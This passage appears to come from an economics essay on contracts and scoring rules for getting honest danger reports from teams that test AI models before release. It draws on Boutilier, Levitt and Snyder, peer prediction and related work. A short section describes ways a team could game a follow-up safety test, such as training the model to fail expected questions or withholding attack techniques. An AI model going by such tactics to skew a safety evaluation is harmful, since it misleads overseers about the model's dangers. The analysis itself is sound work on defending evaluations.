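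Principals can also look for evaluators who start with no stake in the answer. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, explain that independent auditors and outside consultants are valuable because they are not responsible for the situation they judge. They can lose this advantage over time. An auditor who later realizes that he missed a fraud has his own mistake to hide, and a consultant who has helped reorganize a company is no longer a neutral judge of its performance. Levitt and Snyder suggest that this may be why consulting relationships tend to be short. They also note that a manager sometimes hires a consultant to support a position he already holds.

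A stake does no harm if it makes the evaluator want what the principal wants. Suppose the release of a safe model raises the value of the team's shares by $100,000, and the release of a dangerous one lowers it by $200,000. The team then wants a release whenever it believes the probability of danger is below one-third. If the possible loss were $400,000, the team would want a release only when that probability was below 0.2, as the principal does, and Boutilier's analysis implies that it would need no further payment to keep its report on the correct side of the threshold. Levitt and Snyder give the example of an airline pilot, whose reports about the aircraft are trustworthy because he flies in it. They add that an airline with doubts about a mechanic could send him along on the flight. Engineers are harder to put in this position, since few could cover a loss of $400,000 and a company's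 share price depends on much besides one model.

### Paying the team when the principal holds back

If the principal can't remove a stake, it can offset it. Boutilier proves that a payment rule keeps a self-interested expert honest only if it equals a proper score minus the expert's gain from the resulting decision. In the running example, the principal pays the usual score and deducts $100,000 if it releases the model. It could instead add $100,000 if it holds the model back, which gives the team the same incentives but leaves it with $100,000 more than the deduction would, whether or not the model is released.

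With the added payment, the team receives its score plus $100,000 whatever the principal decides. A team that believes the probability is 0.3 expects $890,000 if it reports 0.3 and about $880,000 if it reports just under 0.2. Only the score now depends on the team's report, and an honest report gives the highest expected score.

The deduction is cheaper for the principal, but it may lead the team not to report at all. Suppose k is only $100,000 and the team believes 0.5. With the deduction, honest reporting earns the team $75,000. If the team says nothing and the principal releases the model, the team gets $100,000. With the added payment, it expects $175,000 from an honest report and has no reason to stay silent. Boutilier notes that an employer may not need to pay for participation, because it can order its staff to produce a forecast.

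The smallest payment that never makes silence more attractive is $100,000 for a hold and nothing otherwise. The team then earns the same whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. It also has no reason to run the tests, so the principal still needs a score to motivate that work.

Offsetting also requires the principal to know what a release is worth to the team. Suppose the principal pays $90,000 for a hold when the true stake is $100,000. The team still gains $10,000 from a release, so it reports just under 0.2 whenever its belief is between 0.2 and 0.3. If the principal pays $110,000, the team prefers a hold and reports 0.2 whenever its belief is between 0.1 and 0.2. In general, under the quadratic rule, an error of δ in estimating the stake leads the team to misreport beliefs in a band √(δ/k) wide. Narrowing the band to 0.05 with k at $1 million requires knowing the stake to within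 $2,500. The kinked rule is much less sensitive to such errors. With the kink at 0.2 and a largest score payment of $1 million, an error of $10,000 leaves a band only 0.008 wide.

Estimating the stake this accurately is difficult when it includes shares, hopes of promotion and the goodwill of colleagues. The principal can't rely on the team's own estimate, because a team that expects compensation has reason to exaggerate. The cost of compensation also rises with the number of evaluators. Compensating ten evaluators with a stake of $100,000 each would cost $1 million every time the principal held a model back. Boutilier finds that the subsidy also grows in proportion to the number of experts in a market where they revise a shared forecast one after another. Even so, $1 million is small compared with the $5 million that the principal expects to lose by releasing a model with a 0.3 chance of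 being dangerous.

A principal could try to save this money by keeping its threshold secret. Boutilier argues that secrecy can reduce the temptation to misreport but can't eliminate it. Suppose the team thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Lowering its report by d then raises the chance of a release by d, which is worth $100,000 × d to the team, but costs it $1 million × d² in score. The team does best by lowering its report by 0.05, and the principal can add 0.05 back.

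But few teams will know so little about their employer. If the team can narrow the threshold to between 0.1 and 0.3, it will report 0.1 when it believes 0.3, which is a bigger lie than it would have told if it had known the threshold exactly. Offsetting also works when the threshold is secret, because the principal can promise to adjust the payment for whichever decision it makes.

### Rewarding early bad news

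So far the team has only judged the model. Levitt and Snyder study the common case where the people who know most about a project's prospects are also responsible for making it succeed. Their agent works on a project, privately learns its chance of success, and can warn the principal, who may then cancel the project. The agent can't be made to pay for failure.

To see what a warning costs, suppose a project earns the principal $2.5 million if it succeeds and loses $2.5 million if it fails. If the team makes no extra effort, the chance of success, q, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the team puts in $50,000 of extra effort, q is the higher of two independent draws from that range, which raises its average from one-half to two-thirds.

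If the principal never cancels the project, it can pay $300,000 for success and nothing for failure. The extra effort adds one-sixth to the chance of success, which raises the team's expected pay enough to cover its cost. The team also has no reason to hide bad news, because its pay depends only on the outcome. The principal can still act on a warning in any way that leaves the outcome visible, such as buying a licence for a rival technology. Levitt and Snyder prove that under these conditions the principal pays nothing extra for warnings.

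If the principal cancels a project in response to a warning, the team loses what it expected to earn from continuing. A team with a q of 0.2 expects $60,000 if the project continues, so it will keep quiet unless it is paid at least that much on cancellation. But a payment for cancellation also protects a team that made no effort and ended up with a bad project, so the principal has to raise the reward for success as well to restore the motive to work.

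| What the principal does | Pay for success | Pay if cancelled | Team's average pay | Principal's average gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | $300,000 | none | $200,000 | $633,000 |
| Cancels if q is below 1/3 | $405,000 | $135,000 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| Cancels if q is below 1/2 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $425,000 | $617,000 |
| Cancels if q is below 1/2 and accepts low effort | $0 | $0 | $0 | $625,000 |

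The cutoff of one-third is very close to the best one here. It means continuing some projects that lose money on average, such as one with a q of 0.4, which has an expected loss of $500,000. Levitt and Snyder show that this is a general feature of the best contract when the principal wants high effort. Cancelling a slightly unprofitable project saves little and clearly weakens the team's motive to work. If a project is almost certain to fail, cancelling it saves a lot and hardly affects that motive, because the project would almost certainly lose money however hard the team had worked.

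This contract depends on the principal's restraint, because once the team has admitted that q is 0.4, the principal would rather cancel. If it can't commit to letting such projects continue, it will cancel everything below one-half, and in this example it then does better by not asking for warnings. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the team make the decision. If the team is paid $405,000 for success and $135,000 for cancellation, it prefers to cancel exactly when q is below one-third. They also mention less formal ways to limit interference, such as moving a group off site with its own budget, or having a boss who is too busy to intervene often.

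In every contract that rewards effort, the team earns most for success, less for an early warning and least for a failure it didn't warn about. Levitt and Snyder point to the same ranking in honour codes that punish people less if they come forward, and in courts that give lighter sentences after a guilty plea.

How much of this applies to a dangerous model depends on what the team does and how the principal responds. A team that only runs tests can't make the model safer, so paying it for bad news doesn't weaken any motive to do so. A team that also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests is in the position of Levitt and Snyder's agent. If everyone learns whether the model is dangerous even when the principal holds it back, the team's pay can still depend on the truth, and the principal doesn't have to pay extra for the warning. If the truth comes out only after a release, holding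 the model back hides the quality of the team's work, just as a cancellation does. Retraining the model after a warning has a similar effect, because the final model reveals little about the one the team delivered.

### Why complete honesty can cost too much

Boutilier's payments depend on the truth, whereas Krishna and Morgan's depend only on the report. In the earlier example of an evaluator with a bias b of 0.05 towards wider release, payments based only on the report could make the evaluator completely honest, but they cost too much to be the best contract.

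This is because getting honest reports about the best states means paying more for honest reports about all the others. Suppose the principal stops paying for exact reports when s, the extent of release that would be safe, is above 0.9, and chooses 0.95 in all those states. The lost precision lowers its payoff by about 0.0001 on average. But an evaluator who sees a state just below 0.9 now has less to gain by exaggerating, because it can no longer get a release wider than 0.95. The principal can therefore cut its payment by the same amount in that state and every state below it. The average payment falls from 0.05 to about 0.043, a saving roughly 90 times the loss from reduced precision.

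The same reasoning justifies further cuts until the principal pays only in a small range of bad states. In the version of the model used here, that range never covers more than a quarter of the scale. Contracts help most when the evaluator's bias is moderate. If the bias is small, the evaluator's unpaid reports already convey a good deal, and if it is 0.5 or more, honesty costs the principal more than it is worth.

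Krishna and Morgan find that full honesty is still too expensive even if the principal can commit to its decision as well as its payments. But committing to the decision allows a much cheaper arrangement.

### Limiting the decision

The principal can let the evaluator decide, within limits. In the same example, an evaluator with complete freedom chooses s + 0.05 in every state, so the principal's loss is always 0.05², or 0.0025. If the principal forbids any release wider than 0.95, the evaluator's choices stay the same for states up to 0.9. In higher states the evaluator chooses 0.95, which is what the principal would choose if it knew only that s was between 0.9 and 1. The average loss falls to about 0.0023.

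| Arrangement when b is 0.05 | Principal's average loss, including payments |
|---|---|
| Payment for exact reports in every state | 0.0500 |
| Unpaid talk, principal decides | 0.0159 |
| Best payments, principal decides | 0.0125 |
| Evaluator decides freely | 0.0025 |
| Evaluator decides, up to a limit of 0.95 | 0.0023 |

Delegation does well because the evaluator uses everything it knows, and the principal suffers only from the evaluator's slight preference for wider release. Talk loses most of the detail in what the evaluator knows. Krishna and Morgan show that the best contract under full commitment adds some payments for very narrow releases, but by their formulas this reduces the loss only from 0.00233 to 0.00231, so payments add almost nothing in this example once the principal can commit to a limit. As the bias b grows, the limit must be stricter and delegation becomes less attractive.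 When b is 0.2, the best limit without payments is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.029, still less than half of the 0.061 from unpaid talk.

This works only if the principal leaves permitted choices alone. If the evaluator chooses 0.55, the principal can work out that s is 0.50 and will want to narrow the release. An evaluator who expects this will go back to giving vague or exaggerated advice. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who deals with a long series of evaluators, and finds that delegation up to a threshold is the best scheme when the evaluators' bias is small.

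Economists have studied limits on agents' choices since the 1970s. Amador and Bagwell (2013) credit Bengt Holmström with observing in 1977 that principals commonly let agents choose anything within a single range. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) look for the best set of permitted decisions when the principal can't tie payments to the agent's choice. A single range is best if the two parties' preferences are similar enough, but otherwise the best set may have gaps.

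Gaps can also be useful when nobody is biased. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies an agent who agrees with the principal about which action is best but has to make an effort to find out. An agent who knows little does best to choose a middling action, so removing or penalizing those actions increases the loss from staying uninformed. In the uniform example, an unbiased evaluator who hasn't investigated chooses 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. If the principal forbids everything between 0.3 and 0.7, this loss rises to 0.123, while an evaluator who learns the state loses only 0.005 on average. The benefit of investigating therefore rises from 0.083 to 0.118.

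For an AI model, a limit could be a standing rule on what the internal team can approve on its own. A board might let the team approve anything up to a release to all paying customers, but not the publication of the model's weights (the numbers that would let anyone run and modify it). The team could then use its knowledge to choose among many kinds of restricted release, and the board would promise not to second-guess its choice.

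Such a rule suits a team that wants slightly more release than the board does. It does not help with a team that gains a flat $100,000 from release whatever the truth, because that team will always approve the widest release the rule allows. The board is then in effect making the decision itself, without the team's information. The board also cannot set an intermediate limit if the only choice is between releasing the model and holding it back.

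Limiting the size of a release can still make a flat stake less dangerous if the stake grows with that size. Suppose the board first allows a release to only a tenth of customers, and both the team's gain and the possible harm shrink in proportion. The stake falls to $10,000, so under the quadratic rule with k at $1 million, the misreporting band narrows from 0.316 to 0.1. The principal's expected cost from a wrong release at a belief of 0.3 falls from $5 million to $0.5 million. This works only if the wider release depends on new evidence. If it follows automatically from the first report, the team still has the full $100,000 to gain by misreporting.

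Szalay's argument counts against this kind of caution, because a small initial release is a middling option that a team can recommend without having done its tests. A board that wants to keep the option could make it less attractive, for example by requiring a team that recommends it to run the full set of tests before the model goes to anyone else.

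## When the truth comes late, rarely or only after release

A principal can only pay out on a scoring rule once it knows whether the model was dangerous. It may learn this after release, from how customers and criminals use the model. If it holds the model back, nobody finds out, so a team that warned of danger can't show that it was right, and the principal can check only favourable reports against what happened.

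Suppose the principal pays the quadratic score after a release and nothing after a hold. A team that is certain the model is dangerous can report just under 0.2 and still collect $360,000, because the quadratic rule pays something even for a poor forecast. An honest report would lead to a hold and earn the team nothing. Every team will therefore report less than 0.2, even if it has no stake in the release. If the principal instead pays $1 million for a hold, every team will warn of danger, because no score pays more than that.

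### A flat payment for holding back

The payment should leave a team with a belief of exactly 0.2 indifferent between having the model released and having it held back. That team expects a score of 0.84k if the model is released, or $840,000 when k is $1 million, so the principal promises $840,000 whenever it holds a model back.

A team with a belief p above 0.2 can get the model released only by reporting less than 0.2, and its best such report is just under the threshold. This pays 0.36k if the model is dangerous and 0.96k if it is safe, so the team expects

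0.36kp + 0.96k(1 − p) = k(0.96 − 0.6p)

This is less than 0.84k for every p above 0.2, so the team does better by warning. A team whose belief p is below 0.2 expects k(1 − p(1 − p)) from an honest report, which is more than 0.84k. Honesty is therefore best on both sides of the threshold. For any other threshold t below one-half, the payment of 0.84k becomes k(1 − t(1 − t)).

The contract gives the team no reason to say how dangerous it believes the model is, since the team earns the same $840,000 whether its belief is 0.25 or 0.95. The contract is enough for the release decision, but the principal might also want to know how carefully to guard the model it has held back.

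Now suppose the team gains B from a release. It understates its belief whenever k(0.96 − 0.6p) + B is more than 0.84k, which means whenever p is between 0.2 and

t + B/(0.6k)

With B at $100,000 and k at $1 million, this upper limit is about 0.367, compared with 0.516 under the ordinary quadratic rule with the truth always visible. The flat payment does better because it pays more for bad news. A team that believes 0.4 would expect only $760,000 from an honest report under the ordinary rule. With the flat payment, narrowing the band to 0.05 takes a k of about $3.3 million instead of $40 million, although each hold then costs the principal $2.8 million.

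| Payment for a hold | The team warns if its belief is above (no stake) | The team warns if its belief is above (stake of $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | never warns | never warns |
| $800,000 | 0.267 | 0.433 |
| $840,000 | 0.200 | 0.367 |
| $900,000 | 0.113 | 0.267 |
| $940,000 | 0.064 | 0.200 |

The principal can restore honesty by adding the stake to the flat payment, for a total of $940,000, but this again requires knowing the stake.

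The flat payment also gives the team a stronger incentive to investigate. The tests that move its belief from 0.16 to either 0.02 or 0.3 raise its expected pay by $44,600, compared with $19,600 under the ordinary quadratic rule. If the team has a stake that the principal hasn't offset, the gain drops to $14,600, because the team will seek a release whatever the tests show.

A guaranteed payment is especially attractive to people who dislike risk. With no stake, the cautious team from the earlier examples prefers the guaranteed $840,000 whenever its belief is above about 0.12, so the principal will hold back some models that it should release.

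Delay causes a similar distortion. Suppose the truth takes five years to emerge and the team discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so that $1 million in five years is worth about $621,000 today. If the principal pays for a hold immediately but pays scores after five years, even a team that is certain the model is safe will ask for a hold. The principal can avoid this by also delaying payment for holds by five years, but the team still gains from a release immediately. That gain then counts for more relative to the delayed payments, and the team understates beliefs up to about 0.47.

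### Advice that decides what anyone sees

The same difficulty arises whenever an expert's forecast influences which of several options the principal tries. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option. The principal takes the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates a flaw that Othman and Sandholm found in this scheme in 2010.

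In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, choosing the one with the higher chance of profit in the final forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is one-third. The market pays her for how much she improves the forecast for the option that the company takes. If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn two-ninths of the score size for her correction, while the company makes the worse investment.

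Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market, experts do strictly better by reporting honestly on every option only if the decision-maker has some chance of taking each option, whatever the forecasts are. With a single expert, this requirement has only rare exceptions. The decision-maker must also divide the score by the probability of the option it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any.

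In the running example, the principal could release one in every hundred models that the team warns about, and multiply the team's score by 100 when it does. On average, the team would earn the same as if the truth were always visible. For a model that the team gives a 0.9 probability of being dangerous, this policy costs the principal an extra $350,000 on average, since releasing such a model is $35 million worse than holding it back. If the model were released and proved dangerous, the principal would also owe the team $99 million for its correct warning. A board could hardly defend releasing a model that its own engineers had called dangerous in order to check their forecasting.

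The flat payment avoids this randomness because it requires less of the team. It gives the team a strict reason to put the model on the correct side of the threshold, but a strict reason to be exact only when the team favours release. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that a principal who always follows the expert's recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation itself and how much the principal should expect to gain from following it. If the principal also rewards accuracy about anything else, the expert has a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. For instance, an expert paid purely for accuracy would prefer an option that is certain to end badly to a better one with uncertain results.

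They show that every sound contract of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. In the example with the $840,000 payment, releasing the model instead of holding it back gains the principal $10 million if the model is safe and costs it $40 million if the model is dangerous, a difference of $50 million. A team that reports 0 receives $1 million if the model is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, so its pay varies by 2 percent of that difference. A team that reports just under 0.2 receives $960,000 if the model is safe and $360,000 if it is dangerous, a gap of $600,000, or 1.2 percent. A team that reports a lower number in effect buys more shares, which it wants only if it expects the release to go well.

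When a release has only two possible outcomes, the principal can infer the team's whole forecast from the expected gain. With more outcomes, different forecasts can have the same expected gain. For example, a release that will probably cause minor trouble can have the same expected gain as one that will probably go well but might cause a disaster. No contract of this type can give the team a strict incentive to tell the principal which of the two it faces.

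Oesterheld and Conitzer's result also rules out contracts that let an expert profit from the project's failure. The kinked rule from the earlier discussion of limited liability is such a contract, since it pays $600,000 to a team that reports a probability of danger of 0.16 or more on a model that proves dangerous. If the truth comes out only after a release, a team that believes the probability is 0.9 can report 0.18, see the model released and expect to earn $540,000. The principal has to make the reward for a warning high enough that the team doesn't gain by underreporting, or use a different rule. Another option is to have experts compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that, with two or more experts whose scores add up to zero, the principal can always take its preferred action without randomizing.

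### Why a track record may not help

A principal might hope to learn over many releases whose judgement to trust. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem for a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom is better informed. An outsider sees the decisions, the advice and the results of the decisions, and tries to work out which of the two knows more. The outsider scores every round in the same way and compares the averages. The decision-maker and the adviser care only about winning this comparison.

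One case in the paper closely resembles the choice between holding and releasing, with a safe option whose result is always the same and a risky one. If the decision-maker moves first, no such scoring system can reliably identify the better-informed party. An adviser who knows that a hold was a mistake can't prove it, because nobody will ever see what a release would have done.

If the adviser has to speak first, a simple scoring system works. The adviser scores zero if the decision-maker holds. After a release, his score is the value of the option he recommended minus the value of the other option, with the value of a hold already known. A better-informed adviser will avoid losses on average, and a better-informed decision-maker can make sure that the adviser suffers them. This is a reason to have an internal team put its advice in writing before the manager decides.

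But the system can reward the manager for bad decisions. She can show that she knows more than the team by releasing a model that the team wrongly called safe, because the harm counts against the team. When the team is right to recommend a release, she does best to hold the model back so that the team gets no credit. Babichenko proves a related result for the case where both choose at the same time: no scoring system that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the benefit that the decision-maker could have achieved by choosing well, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

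### Rare harms

Even when a release reveals the truth, a small probability is hard to score. Suppose a team believes that there is a 1 percent chance of danger and reports 0.1 percent. With k at $1 million, this costs it k × 0.009², or $81, under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule with the same k, the expected cost is

k(0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999))

which is about $14,067. The logarithmic rule is over 170 times as strict, but nearly all of this strictness comes from what happens in the one case in a hundred where the model is dangerous. The team then owes $6.9 million, compared with $4.6 million if it had been honest. Because these fines have no upper limit, Chen and colleagues leave the logarithmic rule out of their definition of a scoring rule.

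A fine deters only people who expect to pay it. Suppose the principal can't collect more than $1 million from the team. If the model is dangerous, both reports lead to the same fine, and so does a report of 0. A report of 0 costs the team $10,000 on average, while an honest report of 1 percent costs it $19,950, because the rule also charges the team a little for every warning about a safe model. The cap therefore makes a rule that was very strict about small probabilities reward the team for ignoring them.

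The flat payment for a hold doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the harm from a dangerous model is $9.99 billion instead of $40 million, while holding back a safe one still costs $10 million. The principal's threshold falls to 0.001, and by the formula above it should pay about $999,000 for a hold. A team with a $100,000 stake will now understate any belief up to about 0.101, a hundred times the threshold. If it does so at a belief of 0.1, the principal expects to lose $990 million more than if it held the model back. To stop the team from understating beliefs above 0.002, the principal would need a k of about $100 million and have to pay nearly that much for every hold.

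Experience corrects such errors very slowly. If a team keeps reporting 0.1 percent for models whose true risk is 1 percent, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of the first hundred releases will go wrong. Until one does, the team will look well calibrated and collect nearly the maximum score each time. If a catastrophe does happen, it may bankrupt the developer, which could then neither reward the people who warned about it nor sue the ones who didn't.

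### Noisy signs of the truth

Often the principal never learns the truth for certain but sees something related to it. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, gives the example of a firm that hires a consultant to predict a new product's long-term profits. The profits take years to appear, so the firm pays the consultant based on early sales or customer satisfaction.

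Xia shows that even very weak signs of the truth can be enough to motivate any investigation the expert could feasibly carry out. With two possible truths, the sign only has to be somewhat more likely under one than the other. But under limited liability, the contract's cost can grow without limit as the sign becomes noisier.

The running example shows how fast. Suppose the principal runs a follow-up test a few months after the report, whether or not it has released the model. The principal pays the team for a high report if the follow-up finds the capability, and for a low report if it doesn't. As before, the starting belief is 0.16, and the team's own tests cost it $50,000 and move the belief to 0.02 or 0.3. The team has no stake. The table gives the smallest prizes that make those tests worthwhile for the team.

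| Chance that the follow-up finds the capability in a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm in a safe model | Prize for a confirmed warning | Prize for a confirmed all-clear | Team's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $600,000 | $114,000 | $146,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $1.49 million | $293,000 | $295,000 |
| 15% | 10% | $12.7 million | $1.54 million | $1.43 million |

The team's pay doubles if the follow-up misses half of all dangerous models. It rises almost tenfold, for the same $50,000 of work, if the follow-up barely distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. The prizes have to be large because a team that does the work is only slightly more likely to win them than a team that guesses.

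Xia also compares different signs. Motivating an expert always costs less with a follow-up that flags 70 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones than with one that flags 50 percent and 20 percent, even though neither is more informative for every purpose. The cost depends on how strongly a flag and a clean result point in opposite directions.

The model assumes that the expert's findings and the principal's sign are independent, conditional on the truth. A follow-up test that repeats the team's methods violates this assumption. If the team's attack missed a capability because its prompts were poor, a follow-up with the same prompts will miss it too, and the principal will pay the team for an error that both tests share.

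### Outcomes that only the principal sees

A developer may be the only party that knows how its model behaved after release, because it holds the usage logs. It could avoid paying a team by claiming that the team's forecast was wrong. Bester and Dahm's *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* analyzes this problem for a doctor and a patient, where only the patient knows whether the treatment worked. The doctor either diagnoses carefully or guesses, then recommends a cheap treatment, such as a knee injection, or an expensive one, such as surgery. If the cheap treatment fails, the patient can still have the expensive one later.

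To motivate a careful diagnosis, the doctor's pay after a failed cheap treatment has to be low enough to reflect the harm from the delay. But if the patient pays much less after a failure than after a success, a cured patient will claim to still be in pain. When delay does no harm, a contract can meet both requirements and lead to the ideal outcome. As delay becomes more harmful, the two requirements conflict more. No contract can then achieve the ideal outcome if the cost of diagnosis is moderate and the patient's problem was hard to guess at the start.

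Bester and Dahm find that separating diagnosis from treatment always solves the problem. After a failure, the patient pays the diagnosing doctor little and the treating doctor a lot. The total is high enough that the patient has no reason to lie, and the diagnosing doctor still loses money by being careless.

A developer could copy this by setting aside $1 million for each release. It would pay the testers their quadratic score from that sum and give the rest to a separate team that repairs faults. The developer would pay the full $1 million whatever it said about the outcome, so it couldn't reduce that payment by lying. It might still conceal a dangerous outcome to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, which cost far more than the testers' pay. The arrangement would also give the repair team a reason to argue that the testers were wrong.

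### When the evaluator's reports decide how long testing lasts

Testing for dangerous capabilities can take weeks, and the principal often continues until the team finds something or runs out of time. Gerardi and Maestri (2011), in *A Principal-Agent Model of Sequential Testing*, study this situation with the example of a drug company whose scientists look for a side effect. In each period, the scientists can run one test at a cost. A test can produce conclusive evidence only if the side effect exists, and even then it may miss it. The company sees neither the tests nor the results. It ends the testing when the scientists announce a discovery or the deadline arrives, and the truth emerges once the drug is on sale.

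Suppose an internal team attacks a model in the same way. The team initially believes the model is dangerous with probability 0.16. Each week of attacks costs it $10,000 in effort and, if the model is dangerous, succeeds with probability 0.3. After each failed week, the team becomes more confident that the model is not dangerous.

| Week | Belief at the start of the week | Chance of success that week | Smallest prize that could cover the week's effort |
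|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 4.8% | $208,000 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 1.8% | $544,000 |
| 7 | 0.022 | 0.7% | $1.52 million |

Prizes for a discovery therefore have to be larger in later weeks. But if they rise too quickly, a team that succeeds in week 1 will keep quiet until week 7. Gerardi and Maestri show that the best contract raises the prize over time, but slowly enough that its discounted value falls, so the team announces a discovery at once. In this example, a discovery in week 1 must be worth at least as much to the team as one in week 7, which is worth about $1.5 million in present value. Each extra week of testing therefore means the principal must pay more for a discovery in any earlier week. This helps to explain why, in their model, the principal stops testing sooner than it would if it could watch the work.

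The team can also skip a week's work and claim to have found nothing. The principal then becomes more confident that the model is safe, but the team does not, because it knows it didn't look. To discourage both idleness and lies, the best contract pays the team only when its announcements agree with the truth that emerges later. Better tests make it riskier to invent a discovery, but they also make the team lose hope sooner after a failure, so it needs a stronger incentive to continue. Better tests therefore may not make the contract cheaper.

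The drug company sells the drug with or without a warning, so it always learns whether the scientists were right. An AI developer that holds a model back after a discovery doesn't find out whether its team was right. It can ask the team to demonstrate the attack, which makes the discovery hard evidence, so there is no need to wait for the truth. But a model is released when the team reports that it searched thoroughly and found nothing, and the team can't demonstrate that.

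### Stand-ins for the truth, and how to game them

A developer that wants to score its team therefore needs an observable proxy for x. The most obvious choice is incidents after release. These reflect real harm, but they provide no evidence about models the developer held back, and they depend on much besides the model's capabilities. A dangerous model with few users or strict safeguards may cause no trouble for years. Criminals also rarely reveal which tools they used. If the developer decides which incidents count, a team that reported a low risk will argue that the culprit could have managed without the model. A team whose pay rises with the number of incidents has reason to exaggerate the model's role and little reason to help prevent incidents.

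A repeat test with stronger elicitation avoids some of these problems. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. The principal can run such a test on a model it has not released, so the team can be proved right without anyone being harmed.

A team whose score depends on the repeat test will predict the test's result instead of the truth. Suppose the follow-up finds the capability in 50 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. A team that thinks a model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous then expects the follow-up to find the capability with probability 0.22, so under a quadratic scoring rule it will report 0.22. A principal that wants to hold back models with at least a 0.2 probability of being dangerous must therefore set its threshold for these reports at 0.18. It can calculate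 this threshold only if it knows the follow-up's error rates, which are hard to measure without knowing whether some models are in fact dangerous.

The team can also try to influence the repeat test. It might train the model to fail the kind of questions it expects, or withhold its most effective attack techniques. If it could ensure that the repeat test never found anything, it could skip its own tests and still collect the $293,000 prize for a confirmed all-clear, while honest work earns it only $245,000 after costs. The principal therefore shouldn't let the team run the repeat test or learn in advance which attacks it will include.

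The principal needs to settle other details before it sees the team's report, especially the date of the follow-up, its budget and what counts as finding the capability. Otherwise it can order a weak test when it wants the model to look safe, or keep testing until it finds a reason not to pay. The date also affects what the score measures. Elicitation techniques improve, so a test run three years later may uncover a capability that nobody could have used when the team reported. If the principal scores the team against that result, the next team will learn to predict progress in elicitation as well as the danger of the model it is assessing.

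## Comparing evaluators when nobody knows the truth

The principal can also check a team's report against a second team's report on the same model instead of against the truth. It can do this as soon as both reports arrive, even if it never releases the model.

Suppose two teams each run one test on a model and report either "danger" or "safe". The model is dangerous with probability 0.05. Each test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, the tests err independently, and the teams can't talk to each other.

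### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays both teams if their reports match. Consider a team whose test shows danger. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 safe ones. The team therefore believes that its model is dangerous with probability 40/230, or 0.174. The chance that the other team also sees danger is

0.174 × 0.8 + 0.826 × 0.2 = 0.304

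An honest report of danger will match 30.4 percent of the time, while a false report of "safe" will match 69.6 percent of the time, so the team does better by hiding its finding. The principal then pays for agreement and learns nothing, because a team whose test shows no danger also reports "safe".

Paying teams when their reports agree works only if a team that sees danger expects its peer to have seen it too. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls signals with this property "self-dominating". When danger has a prior probability of 0.05, meeting this condition requires tests that are right more than 95 percent of the time. The scheme therefore fails for rare dangers, which are the ones the principal most needs teams to report.

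### Scoring the prediction behind the report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a remedy that they called peer prediction, and *Management Science* published it in 2005. The principal treats each report as a forecast of what the other team will say, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. A report of "danger" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "danger" with probability 0.304. A report of "safe" counts as a forecast of 0.208, which is what a team believes after a safe result. Under the quadratic rule with k at $1 million, the payments are:

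| Team's report | Forecast it implies | Pay if the peer says "danger" | Pay if the peer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.304 | $516,000 | $907,000 |
| Safe | 0.208 | $372,000 | $957,000 |

A team that has seen danger expects about $788,300 if it says so and $779,000 if it doesn't. Honesty is the better choice as long as the other team is honest too, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. The teams don't need to do this calculation themselves, but they have to trust the principal to do it correctly.

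The method also works only if a team's finding changes what that team expects its peer to report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that did not meet this requirement. The scheme compared each grader's grade with a statistic that was independent of the grader's own observation, so a grader who always gave the same grade scored at least as well as an honest one.

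In the running example, the dependence exists but is weak. The two forecasts differ by only 0.097, so a lie costs k × 0.097², or about $9,300, far below the $100,000 stake. However, a lie doesn't always change the release decision. One danger result raises the probability of danger only to 0.174, below the principal's threshold of 0.2, while two raise it to 0.457, so the principal holds the model back only if both teams report danger. For a team that has seen danger, reporting "safe" prevents the model from being held back 30.4 percent of the time. The lie is therefore worth $30,400 on average, still over three times its cost.

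Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments until they outweigh any outside interest, which requires a k of about $3.3 million in this example. They warn that larger payments can lead evaluators to work harder than the principal wants. Here, though, the quadratic rule gives evaluators too little reason to work. A team that skips the test does best by saying "safe", and running the test raises its expected score by only about $2,140. If the test costs $50,000 of effort, k would have to be about $23 million to make running it worthwhile.

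A kinked rule does better here too. Suppose the principal pays $1 million if both teams say "danger", $299,000 if both say "safe", and nothing if they disagree. The prizes are inversely proportional to how often each answer should occur, which is 23 percent of the time for "danger" and 77 percent for "safe". Zhang and colleagues describe this design as "peer truth serum". Hiding a danger result now costs a team about $96,600, and running the test raises its expected pay by $22,200.

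### When the principal doesn't know the odds

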